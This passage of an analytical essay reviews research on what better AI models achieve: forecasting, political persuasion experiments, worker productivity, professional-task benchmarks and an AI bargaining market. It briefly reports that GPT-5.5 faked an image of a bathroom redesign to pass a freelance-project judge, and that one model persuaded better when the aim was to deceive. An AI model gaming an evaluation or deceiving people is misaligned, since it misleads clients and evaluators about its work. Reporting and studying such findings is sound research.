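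Even the best predictions were poor, and hardly better than a simple four-variable model's. The errors depended much more on the child than on the method, so the teams tended to fail on the same children. A more sophisticated analysis of the same data would probably have helped little. But the interviews may have missed things that mattered, such as a good teacher or a parent's new job, and better information might have improved the predictions.

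Travis Martin and colleagues (2016) studied how far posts spread on Twitter, where the effects of chance seem to grow. Each share shows a post to new readers who may share it again, so a lucky start can make one post spread much further than another of equal quality. The researchers' best model used a very large amount of data about the posts and their authors, but it explained less than half of the variance in how far posts spread. In simulations, they could do much better only if all the posts were equally appealing and they knew exactly how appealing the posts were. Small errors in judging a post's appeal made its spread much harder to predict.

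AI can reduce forecasting errors caused by missing information, since it can read far more than any person, but it can do much less about errors caused by chance. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days however good the computer is, and forecasts of elections and wars may also become useless beyond some number of months or years. If there is such a limit, different AI systems would probably stop improving at about the same score, as the teams in Salganik's challenge did. That has not happened on ForecastBench so far.

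### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Their prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. On market questions, Cassi's system beats the market price by 0.022 in Brier score, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. The difference of 0.005 is small, and the margins of error are several times larger.

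Their reason for the prediction has much less support. They expected trained people to be close to the limit already, but results up to the human level can't show whether AI systems will stop there or continue past it. AI systems reached that level a few months earlier than the 2025 trend implied, which would not have happened if they had been slowing down near a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a much fairer comparison.

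It is also unclear how large an advantage would have to be to count as meaningful, since even a small one can be worth a lot to an investor. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. However, this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and far more people try to beat the market than succeed. FutureSearch's gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio is probably more typical of a good system, and could still be luck.

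Narayanan and Kapoor may be right for longer about other kinds of forecast. Nobody has been able to test good AI forecasters on questions that take years to resolve, because the systems became good too recently. AI systems have also been worse at conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime, according to Astral Codex Ten. Those questions are often the ones that matter most to a government, and they are much harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened without the law.

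## Experiments on how persuasive AI models are

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also covered persuading people to act against their own interests. Few researchers could ethically test that, so most experiments measure changes of opinion on a political issue, which is a milder effect.

In a typical experiment, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read a persuasive message or talk to a persuader, while a control group doesn't. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups afterwards. If the control group averages 50 and the others average 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

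### Written messages

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford, has led three of the largest experiments. The earliest, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. It then asked 25,982 Americans for their opinions on these issues. Some had just read one of the messages, some had read a message by a human researcher, and the rest had read nothing.

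A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Every tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) added about 2.9 points, so going from 70 to 700 billion parameters added only as much as going from 7 to 70 billion. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

The gain from size may have been even smaller among the largest models. On the fitted line, a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. But the best commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, did not significantly outperform the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B, even though 300 billion was a cautious guess at their size. Either Qwen1.5-7B was unusually good for its size, or the line overstates how much extra size helped at that scale.

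Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models were more persuasive. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion, meaning that the model wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The messages' length, readability, moral language and emotional language did not. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size made no detectable difference. The best models already had perfect task completion scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of written messages to level off soon.

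The explanation is plausible, but it came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. The score also gives a dull but coherent message the same full marks as a brilliant one, so it could not have shown whether better arguments are more persuasive.

### Conversations, compute and post-training

The second experiment replaced messages with conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The ceiling found in 2024 therefore reflected the message format as well as the models.

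The researchers estimated how much a model gained from ten times as much training compute.

| Models compared | Gain in points from ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the cleanest test of scale because the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a gain of 1.83 points per tenfold increase comes to about 1.3 points a year.

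The last row is harder to interpret. Its interval includes both zero and 1.59, so it doesn't show that scale has stopped helping. The row also covers only a few models, and each developer uses its own private post-training methods. Those methods seem to matter a great deal, judging by four of the models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect in points |
|---|---|---|
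| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 |

Grok 3 was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o, even though it probably had about 12 times the compute. In a head-to-head test, the newer GPT-4o beat the older version by 3.5 points, although the two are thought to differ only in post-training. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points from scale.

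Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that gains in AI persuasiveness are more likely to come from new post-training than from larger models. That seems right, but intelligence may still matter, because post-training can also make a model much better at reasoning, as it did for DeepSeek's R1. The experiment compared models by compute and didn't test whether models with higher scores on a capability index are more persuasive.

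The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. In a second method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked one. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

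In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg says that developers can make very small models as persuasive as massive ones. However, a big model, a version of GPT-4o, picked the small Llama's replies. This makes the result weaker evidence that a persuader needs little intelligence, but it is still worrying for anyone who hopes to control persuasion by controlling the largest models.

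Telling the model a person's initial opinion, their reasons and, in some versions, personal details such as age and party increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points, a smaller effect than many people had feared. This bears on whether an AI could escape Simonton's peak by adjusting to each listener, but doesn't settle it, because models without this information can still adjust to what the person writes during the conversation.

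### Facts and accuracy

Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Models were less persuasive when instructed to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

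Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The new version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. An automated check rated 81% of claims across all the models as accurate. For the new GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts. The post-training that made this version 3.5 points more persuasive than the old one also made its claims about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. But among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate.

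False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones. A developer who rewards only persuasion may therefore get a less accurate model without intending to.

### AI against expert persuaders

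*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who had strong reasons to win, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. The first three experiments measured participants' opinions on ten British issues, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner and weren't told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to use facts.

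The human persuaders came from four groups, one of which returned for a second attempt after coaching.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

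The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who competed over four rounds. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation.

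The AI models averaged 12.9 points across the three experiments and led on all ten issues. Their lead was largest among people who started out opposed to the position. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, whoever is persuading them.

The coaching gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

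Some of the conditions favored the AI. The debaters had prepared for weeks but could not paste in anything they had written, and they could not start typing until their partner had replied. Debaters normally argue aloud, as canvassers presumably do. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better face to face, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them. They also cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so speech alone might not close the gap.

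### Why the AI was ahead

The most obvious difference between the debaters and the AI was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At the debater's pace, 294 words would take more than eight minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

To test whether speed and length mattered, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as much, roughly 51 words per reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The same models without these limits were 4.2 points more persuasive.

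Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across the groups of people and AI models, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. They found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI that had made the same number of claims. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7.

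The evidence that speed and length affect persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does, because the researchers controlled speed and length directly. The number of claims changed along with them, as did everything else that takes up space in a reply. The earlier experiment helps because it randomly assigned the instruction to use facts, but an AI that follows this instruction may also argue better in other ways.

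The debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters were probably doing something else well, such as choosing claims that would matter to the listener. In the analysis that includes the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this could be chance.

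More claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, the unrestricted AI's 25 additional claims would have added 7.5 points, but they added only 4.2. If the gain follows the logarithm of the number of claims, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in one conversation, or roughly three times as much text, which would take a person a long time to read. In economic terms, the reader's attention is a complement to the AI's output, and improving the AI does not increase that attention.

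### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change their opinion without giving anything up. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to focus on what a donation would achieve.

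In the June 2026 version of the paper, people who talked to Claude gave 17.2p more than a control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more. The widely repeated claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers comes from these figures. That ratio is very uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable, with an interval of 6.4p to 15.1p.

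The experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend from opinions to actions, at least when the stakes are low. It doesn't show how well AI would persuade someone to sign up for a monthly donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most political action, so persuasiveness may not be a single skill.

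Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. If the debaters' effect shrank in the same proportion as AI's, a lead of 4.6 points would now be about 0.7.

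The effect seems to fade fastest at first. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 1% would be left after five months. A small part of the change therefore appears to last, although the two experiments used different models and issues. In both experiments, participants had only one conversation on each issue, and nobody knows whether regular conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

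### Why other studies found parity

AI did less well against people in earlier experiments. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments from before 2024 and found that AI was about as persuasive as people overall. The review covered many kinds of AI, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, so it is weak evidence about today's language models.

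*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only language models and also found them about as persuasive as humans. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny difference that could easily be due to chance.

The estimates behind this average differed widely. About three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so AI was probably ahead in some and behind in others. The models were also old, with five of the 12 estimates coming from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4 and three from Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the estimates were for single messages, the format in which the 2024 experiment also found no AI advantage. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type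 of conversation and the subject together explained most of the differences between studies. With only 12 estimates, though, a formula with several factors will explain a lot even if some of them are irrelevant.

The average and the 2026 result can both be right. The average showed parity for older models that mostly wrote single messages, while the models that won in 2026 were newer, held long conversations and were instructed to use facts. The meta-analysis can't show which of these differences led to the win.

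One of the seven studies had already found an advantage for AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI against people who were paid to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the people, while DeepSeek's V3 was more persuasive only when the aim was to deceive. AI's advantage also shrank over repeated interactions. If that also happens outside the laboratory, an experiment with one conversation per issue may overstate AI's lasting advantage over people.

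### Whether newer models persuade more

The 2026 experiments are a rough test of whether persuasion improves with capability, because the models came out at different times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that the two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, were the most persuasive, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best.

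The models' order by persuasiveness follows the company that made them more closely than their release date. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was far less capable than Grok 4.20 but apparently more persuasive. Some aspect of each company's training seems to matter more than general capability. This agrees with the 2025 experiment, in which an updated GPT-4o was more persuasive than the larger GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

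The averages don't suggest much improvement over time either. The first two experiments were run around November 2025 and the third around April 2026, when newer models such as Opus 4.6 were available. The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments and 12.9 across all three, so the later models can hardly have been much better as a group. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the experiments.

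Results from a year earlier are similar. In the 2025 experiment, the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and post-training achieved 15.9 points, more than the average for the 2026 models. This comparison is unfair because it uses the best results from 2025 but the average from 2026, and the issues were also different. But models improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same period, and an equally large improvement in persuasion would probably have been visible despite these problems.

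Models may still be getting more persuasive at a rate these experiments are too small or too mixed to detect. The 2025 estimate of 1.3 points a year for models with the same post-training would be easy to miss when two versions of one model differ by 3.5 points. A better test would compare one company's models from several years, using identical instructions and the same limit on text length.

### Speed, volume and intelligence

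It is debatable whether AI's lead over the debaters counts as a return to intelligence. Amodei lists speed separately from intelligence when he describes powerful AI, and by that definition much of the lead comes from speed. When the AI was held to the debaters' speed and length, it only matched them. A person who could write 294 words in a second would presumably also become much more persuasive without becoming more intelligent.

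But speed helps only a persuader who also knows what to say. The smallest models in the 2025 experiment could also write much faster than any person, and they were less persuasive than the larger ones. The restricted AI also made about four times as many claims as the debaters had before coaching, in replies of about the same length. Making that many claims takes knowledge and an ability to find the relevant facts, which most people would regard as part of intelligence. The AI had plenty of both knowledge and speed, and each made the other more useful.

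Whether AI's advantage comes from cleverer arguments or from volume affects how much we should expect it to grow. Each new generation of models should extend the advantage if it came from cleverer arguments, but if it came mainly from volume, AI has already gained most of what it can, because models have been writing faster than people can read for years. Someone who fears AI's influence may not care about the distinction, because AI is more persuasive in either case.

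The human persuaders also differed little in ability. The researchers estimated that true ability had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within a typical group, although their figures imply about 2 points among the tournament winners. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points. Choosing the best tenth of ordinary people, paying them more and giving them practice added 2.5 points, and using elite debaters added only about 1 more.

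We would expect a narrow spread if talent matters little when people type to strangers. Such a spread would help explain why intelligence correlates so weakly with sales and leadership. It also makes a tournament among people a poor guide to what other persuaders could do. All the human persuaders typed at roughly human speed, so their results couldn't show how much a faster persuader would gain. The AI models averaged 12.9 points, though someone who had seen only the human results might have concluded that the limit was close to 10.

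The results for the restricted AI offer some support for a limit of that kind. With the same time and space, the AI models in the second experiment were almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, which could mean that little more persuasion is possible with 50 words every minute and a half. But the models had no special training in writing short messages, and two persuaders can be equally good without either being near a limit.

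These results count partly against Narayanan and Kapoor. Trained people fell well short of the most a persuader could achieve in a typed conversation, although they may have been close to the most anyone could achieve at their speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, remains untested, because changing your mind about the pension age or giving part of a £1 bonus to charity doesn't really go against your interests.

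## Experiments that give people AI models of different capability

The economist Ali Merali gave professionals AI models trained with different amounts of compute, and measured how fast and how well the professionals worked and how much they earned. His results show what a worker gains from a better model, as well as from having one at all.

### Translators

Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators for the first experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* and randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of 7, and an average grade of 6 or more earned a $2 bonus.

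Translators without AI took 601 seconds per text on average, and those with any model took 414. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute reduced the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. It also raised earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and bonuses, by $0.19 on an average of $1.18, or about 16%. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from $0.04 to $0.34.

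More compute helped slow translators most. Merali split the translators into a slower and a faster half by their speed on a first text, which they all translated without AI. Each tenfold increase in compute then saved the slower half about 90 seconds per text and the faster half about 21. He reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, but both seem to be percentages of the average time for all translators. The difference would be smaller as a share of each group's own time. Even so, a better model partly made up for a translator's lack of speed, so model capability and translator speed acted more like substitutes than complements.

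### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which has the same title as the earlier paper, extended the design to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant again had one of 13 models or none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Each task paid $15, or $30 if the work got a grade of at least 5 out of 7.

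Task time fell by 8% for each year of model progress, so people using a model released a year later finished about two minutes sooner. Task time fell by 6.3% for each tenfold increase in training compute.

The 8% partly measures the benefit of having any model. Merali included the people without AI, about a third of the sample, in this calculation as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The estimate for compute avoids this problem because it covers only people who had a model. But its margin of error runs from a saving of 16% to a loss of 6%, so it could easily be due to chance.

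Merali also estimates that compute accounts for 56% of the yearly gain and better algorithms for the other 44%. He calculates the algorithm share by subtracting the compute effect from the total, so the problems with both of those estimates also affect it.

### What a thousandfold increase would imply

If every tenfold increase in compute reduces task time by 6.3%, a thousandfold increase reduces it by about 18% (0.937³ ≈ 0.82). A 25-minute task would take just under 21 minutes. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would need a little over four years to increase compute that much. The same calculation for translation gives a reduction of 33%.

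Extrapolating this far is risky, partly because the uncertainty compounds. With the margin of error above, the effect of a thousandfold increase could range from 41% less time to 18% more. The translation models also covered only a little over a hundredfold range of compute, so the calculation depends on the trend continuing beyond the data.

The trend could also slow down or speed up. If a worker spends 10 of the 25 minutes reading the instructions and checking the answer, even an instant model can't bring the time below 10 minutes. But if models became so reliable that nobody needed to check them, most of those 10 minutes would disappear. A curve fitted to today's models can't show when that might happen.

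### Better models without better work

In the 2025 experiment, Merali also had models do some of the tasks alone, and graders marked the quality of the models' answers in the same way as the participants' work. The comparison covers only tasks that needed no other software.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with a weaker model | about 4.3 |
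| People with one of the strongest models | about 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| The strongest models alone | 5.0 to 6.0 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the grades of people using them did not rise. Participants improved on the weaker models' answers but handed in worse work than the strongest models could produce alone. The evidence that the two trends differ is fairly good, since chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in 70 experiments.

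Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, or that they edit a very good answer down towards their own standard. The pay should have discouraged both, because an unedited answer from one of the strongest models would usually have scored at least 5 and doubled the participant's pay. Presumably the people who made these answers worse couldn't tell that the model's work was better than their own.

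Participants may instead never have seen answers that good, because someone who asks a model to improve one paragraph will get less from it than someone who gives it the whole task. Merali monitored the participants' use of the models, so comparing the answers they received with the work they submitted might show which explanation is right. People who spoil good answers need to learn when to trust the model, whereas a better interface could help those who ask for too little.

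Translators, by contrast, produced better work with better models. A translator can paste in the whole text and get back a finished translation, which makes either problem less likely. Better models may therefore improve the quality of work in some jobs but not others.

For an employer, the 2025 result means paying for a stronger model could make staff faster without improving what they produce. It is also a reason to let the model work alone, at least on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

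### Tasks that need other software

AI helped much less with tasks that Merali calls agentic, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Earnings, including bonuses, rose by $1.58 a minute on the other tasks but by only $0.34 on the agentic ones, and the $0.34 rise could be due to chance.

Participants could use the models only through a text chat window, so they had to make the timelines and slides themselves. Many current systems can operate timeline and slide software directly, so the weak gains are evidence about chatbots more than about AI in general.

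Merali also finds that newer models save less time on agentic tasks, where completion time falls by 4.8% a year compared with 10.7% for other tasks. Most of this difference disappears when he controls for participants' backgrounds and experience with AI, which changes the figures to 9.6% and 10.5%.

### The estimate of a 20% productivity gain

Merali estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. He uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by labour's share of the cost of those tasks (57%) and by the average gain on them (175%).

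The 175% figure is extrapolated from the experiment, in which participants with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses. Merali assumes that task time will keep falling by 8% a year. Five years from now, the middle of the decade, the gain would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.75, or 175%.

The 81% is probably too high. It compares the gain with a statistical model's baseline of $0.69 a minute, but the average participant without AI earned $0.98. Participants with AI earned $1.47, or 50% more.

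Average earnings per minute can also rise even when average time does not fall. Suppose two workers each take 25 minutes to do a $15 task, earning 60 cents a minute. If AI lets one finish in 10 minutes but slows the other to 40, their average time is still 25 minutes, but their average earnings rise to 94 cents a minute. In the experiment, average time fell by only about 6%, which could be due to chance.

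A bigger problem is that the formula requires the fall in labour costs, not the rise in productivity. A worker who is 175% more productive does the same job in 36% of the time, so the labour cost falls by 64%. The two measures are almost the same for small changes, but not for one this large.

| Calculation | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| Starting from a 50% gain instead of 81% | 14.5% |
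| Using the 64% fall in labour costs | 7.2% |
| Both changes | 6.4% |

Even the lowest figure is based on the assumptions that short online tasks represent all the work AI can affect, that firms use AI for all of it, and that running the models stays cheap. Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The formula keeps the share of affected tasks at 19.9% however good the models become, and it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, so Merali thinks his figure may be a lower bound. Two corrections reduce the estimate by two-thirds, so it gives little support to either optimism or pessimism.

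### Models working alone on professional tasks

Two large tests measure what models can do without a person's help. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled versions by a model and the professional.

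When the test launched in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly over time.

A win rate of nearly half doesn't mean that a model could do half of the work, because somebody has to find out which half. The experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert reviews the attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse, the expected time is

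model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the share of tasks on which the model's version is better. The table shows how much faster this is than doing everything by hand.

| Model | Tasks won outright | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

A model has to win about 27% of the time (109 / 404 minutes) to save any time. GPT-4o won less often than that and would have slowed the expert down. Models that win more often save more time, but the expert's review still takes 109 minutes. So although GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as the experts, even a model that always won would make an expert only about 3.6 times as fast.

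The formula understates the model's value because an expert could often correct its draft instead of starting again, but it also overstates that value by leaving out the harm from serious mistakes. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 3% of that work catastrophic, meaning that using it could cause real harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis.

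### Models working alone on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done for clients. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the test launched in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

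The scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July.

Part of the rise since the launch comes from a better test setup. The new models could use over 30 professional programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a second AI that criticised each draft. The three new scores are easier to compare with one another, although the budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two.

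If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. Its actual costs were lower because most projects didn't reach the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to tell the successes from the failures.

Judging the quality of an AI's work can be difficult even for another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human judges on earlier models. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. Buyers who judge by appearance may therefore overestimate how much better a new model is. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

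### Why the two tests differ

In October 2025, the best AI scores were almost 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work probably explains more of this gap than a stricter standard does. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index has far more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. A stricter standard explains little of the gap because both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's.

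The freelance projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 hours for the 220 GDPval tasks, but length alone can't explain the gap between the tests. Models win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but their success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

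Both tests' instructions contain nearly everything the model needs, which makes them easier than a real job in that respect. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that models that improve on these tests should also become more useful in practice, but that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole occupations.

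### Bargaining with a stronger or weaker model

When models haggle over a price, unlike in these tests, one side's gain is the other's loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to trade and received a budget of $100. The models then advertised the items, haggled and agreed prices without consulting the employees again.

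Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were 12 or 13% of the price. Some differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

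People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus may have found trades that Haiku missed, which would benefit both sides, or it may have won deals that would otherwise have gone to someone with Haiku. The real market, where everybody had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of 196 across all four markets, so there is little sign that people trade more when everyone has the stronger model.

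The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. With so few people, this could be chance or a real but modest preference. A difference of two or three dollars is hard to notice without knowing what another model would have got for the same item.

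Negotiating style seemed to matter less than the model. Some participants told Claude to bargain hard, and others asked it to be friendly. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but mainly because those sellers had asked for higher prices to begin with. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The evidence on style is weaker than the evidence on capability. Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, but participants chose their own instructions. The estimate for aggressive buyers is also so imprecise that their style could have saved them as much as having Opus did. Anthropic notes that other research on negotiation between AI agents, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion about the effect of model size, but that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that how people instruct their agents does affect the results.

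## Evidence from AI in use: revenue, output and public opinion

If better AI models are as useful in practice as in experiments, customers should pay more for them, firms that use them should produce more, and campaigns that use them should win votes. By late 2026, AI companies' revenue had grown enormously, their customers' output had grown much less, and nobody had found clear signs that AI had swayed an election.

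### Revenue and the capability index

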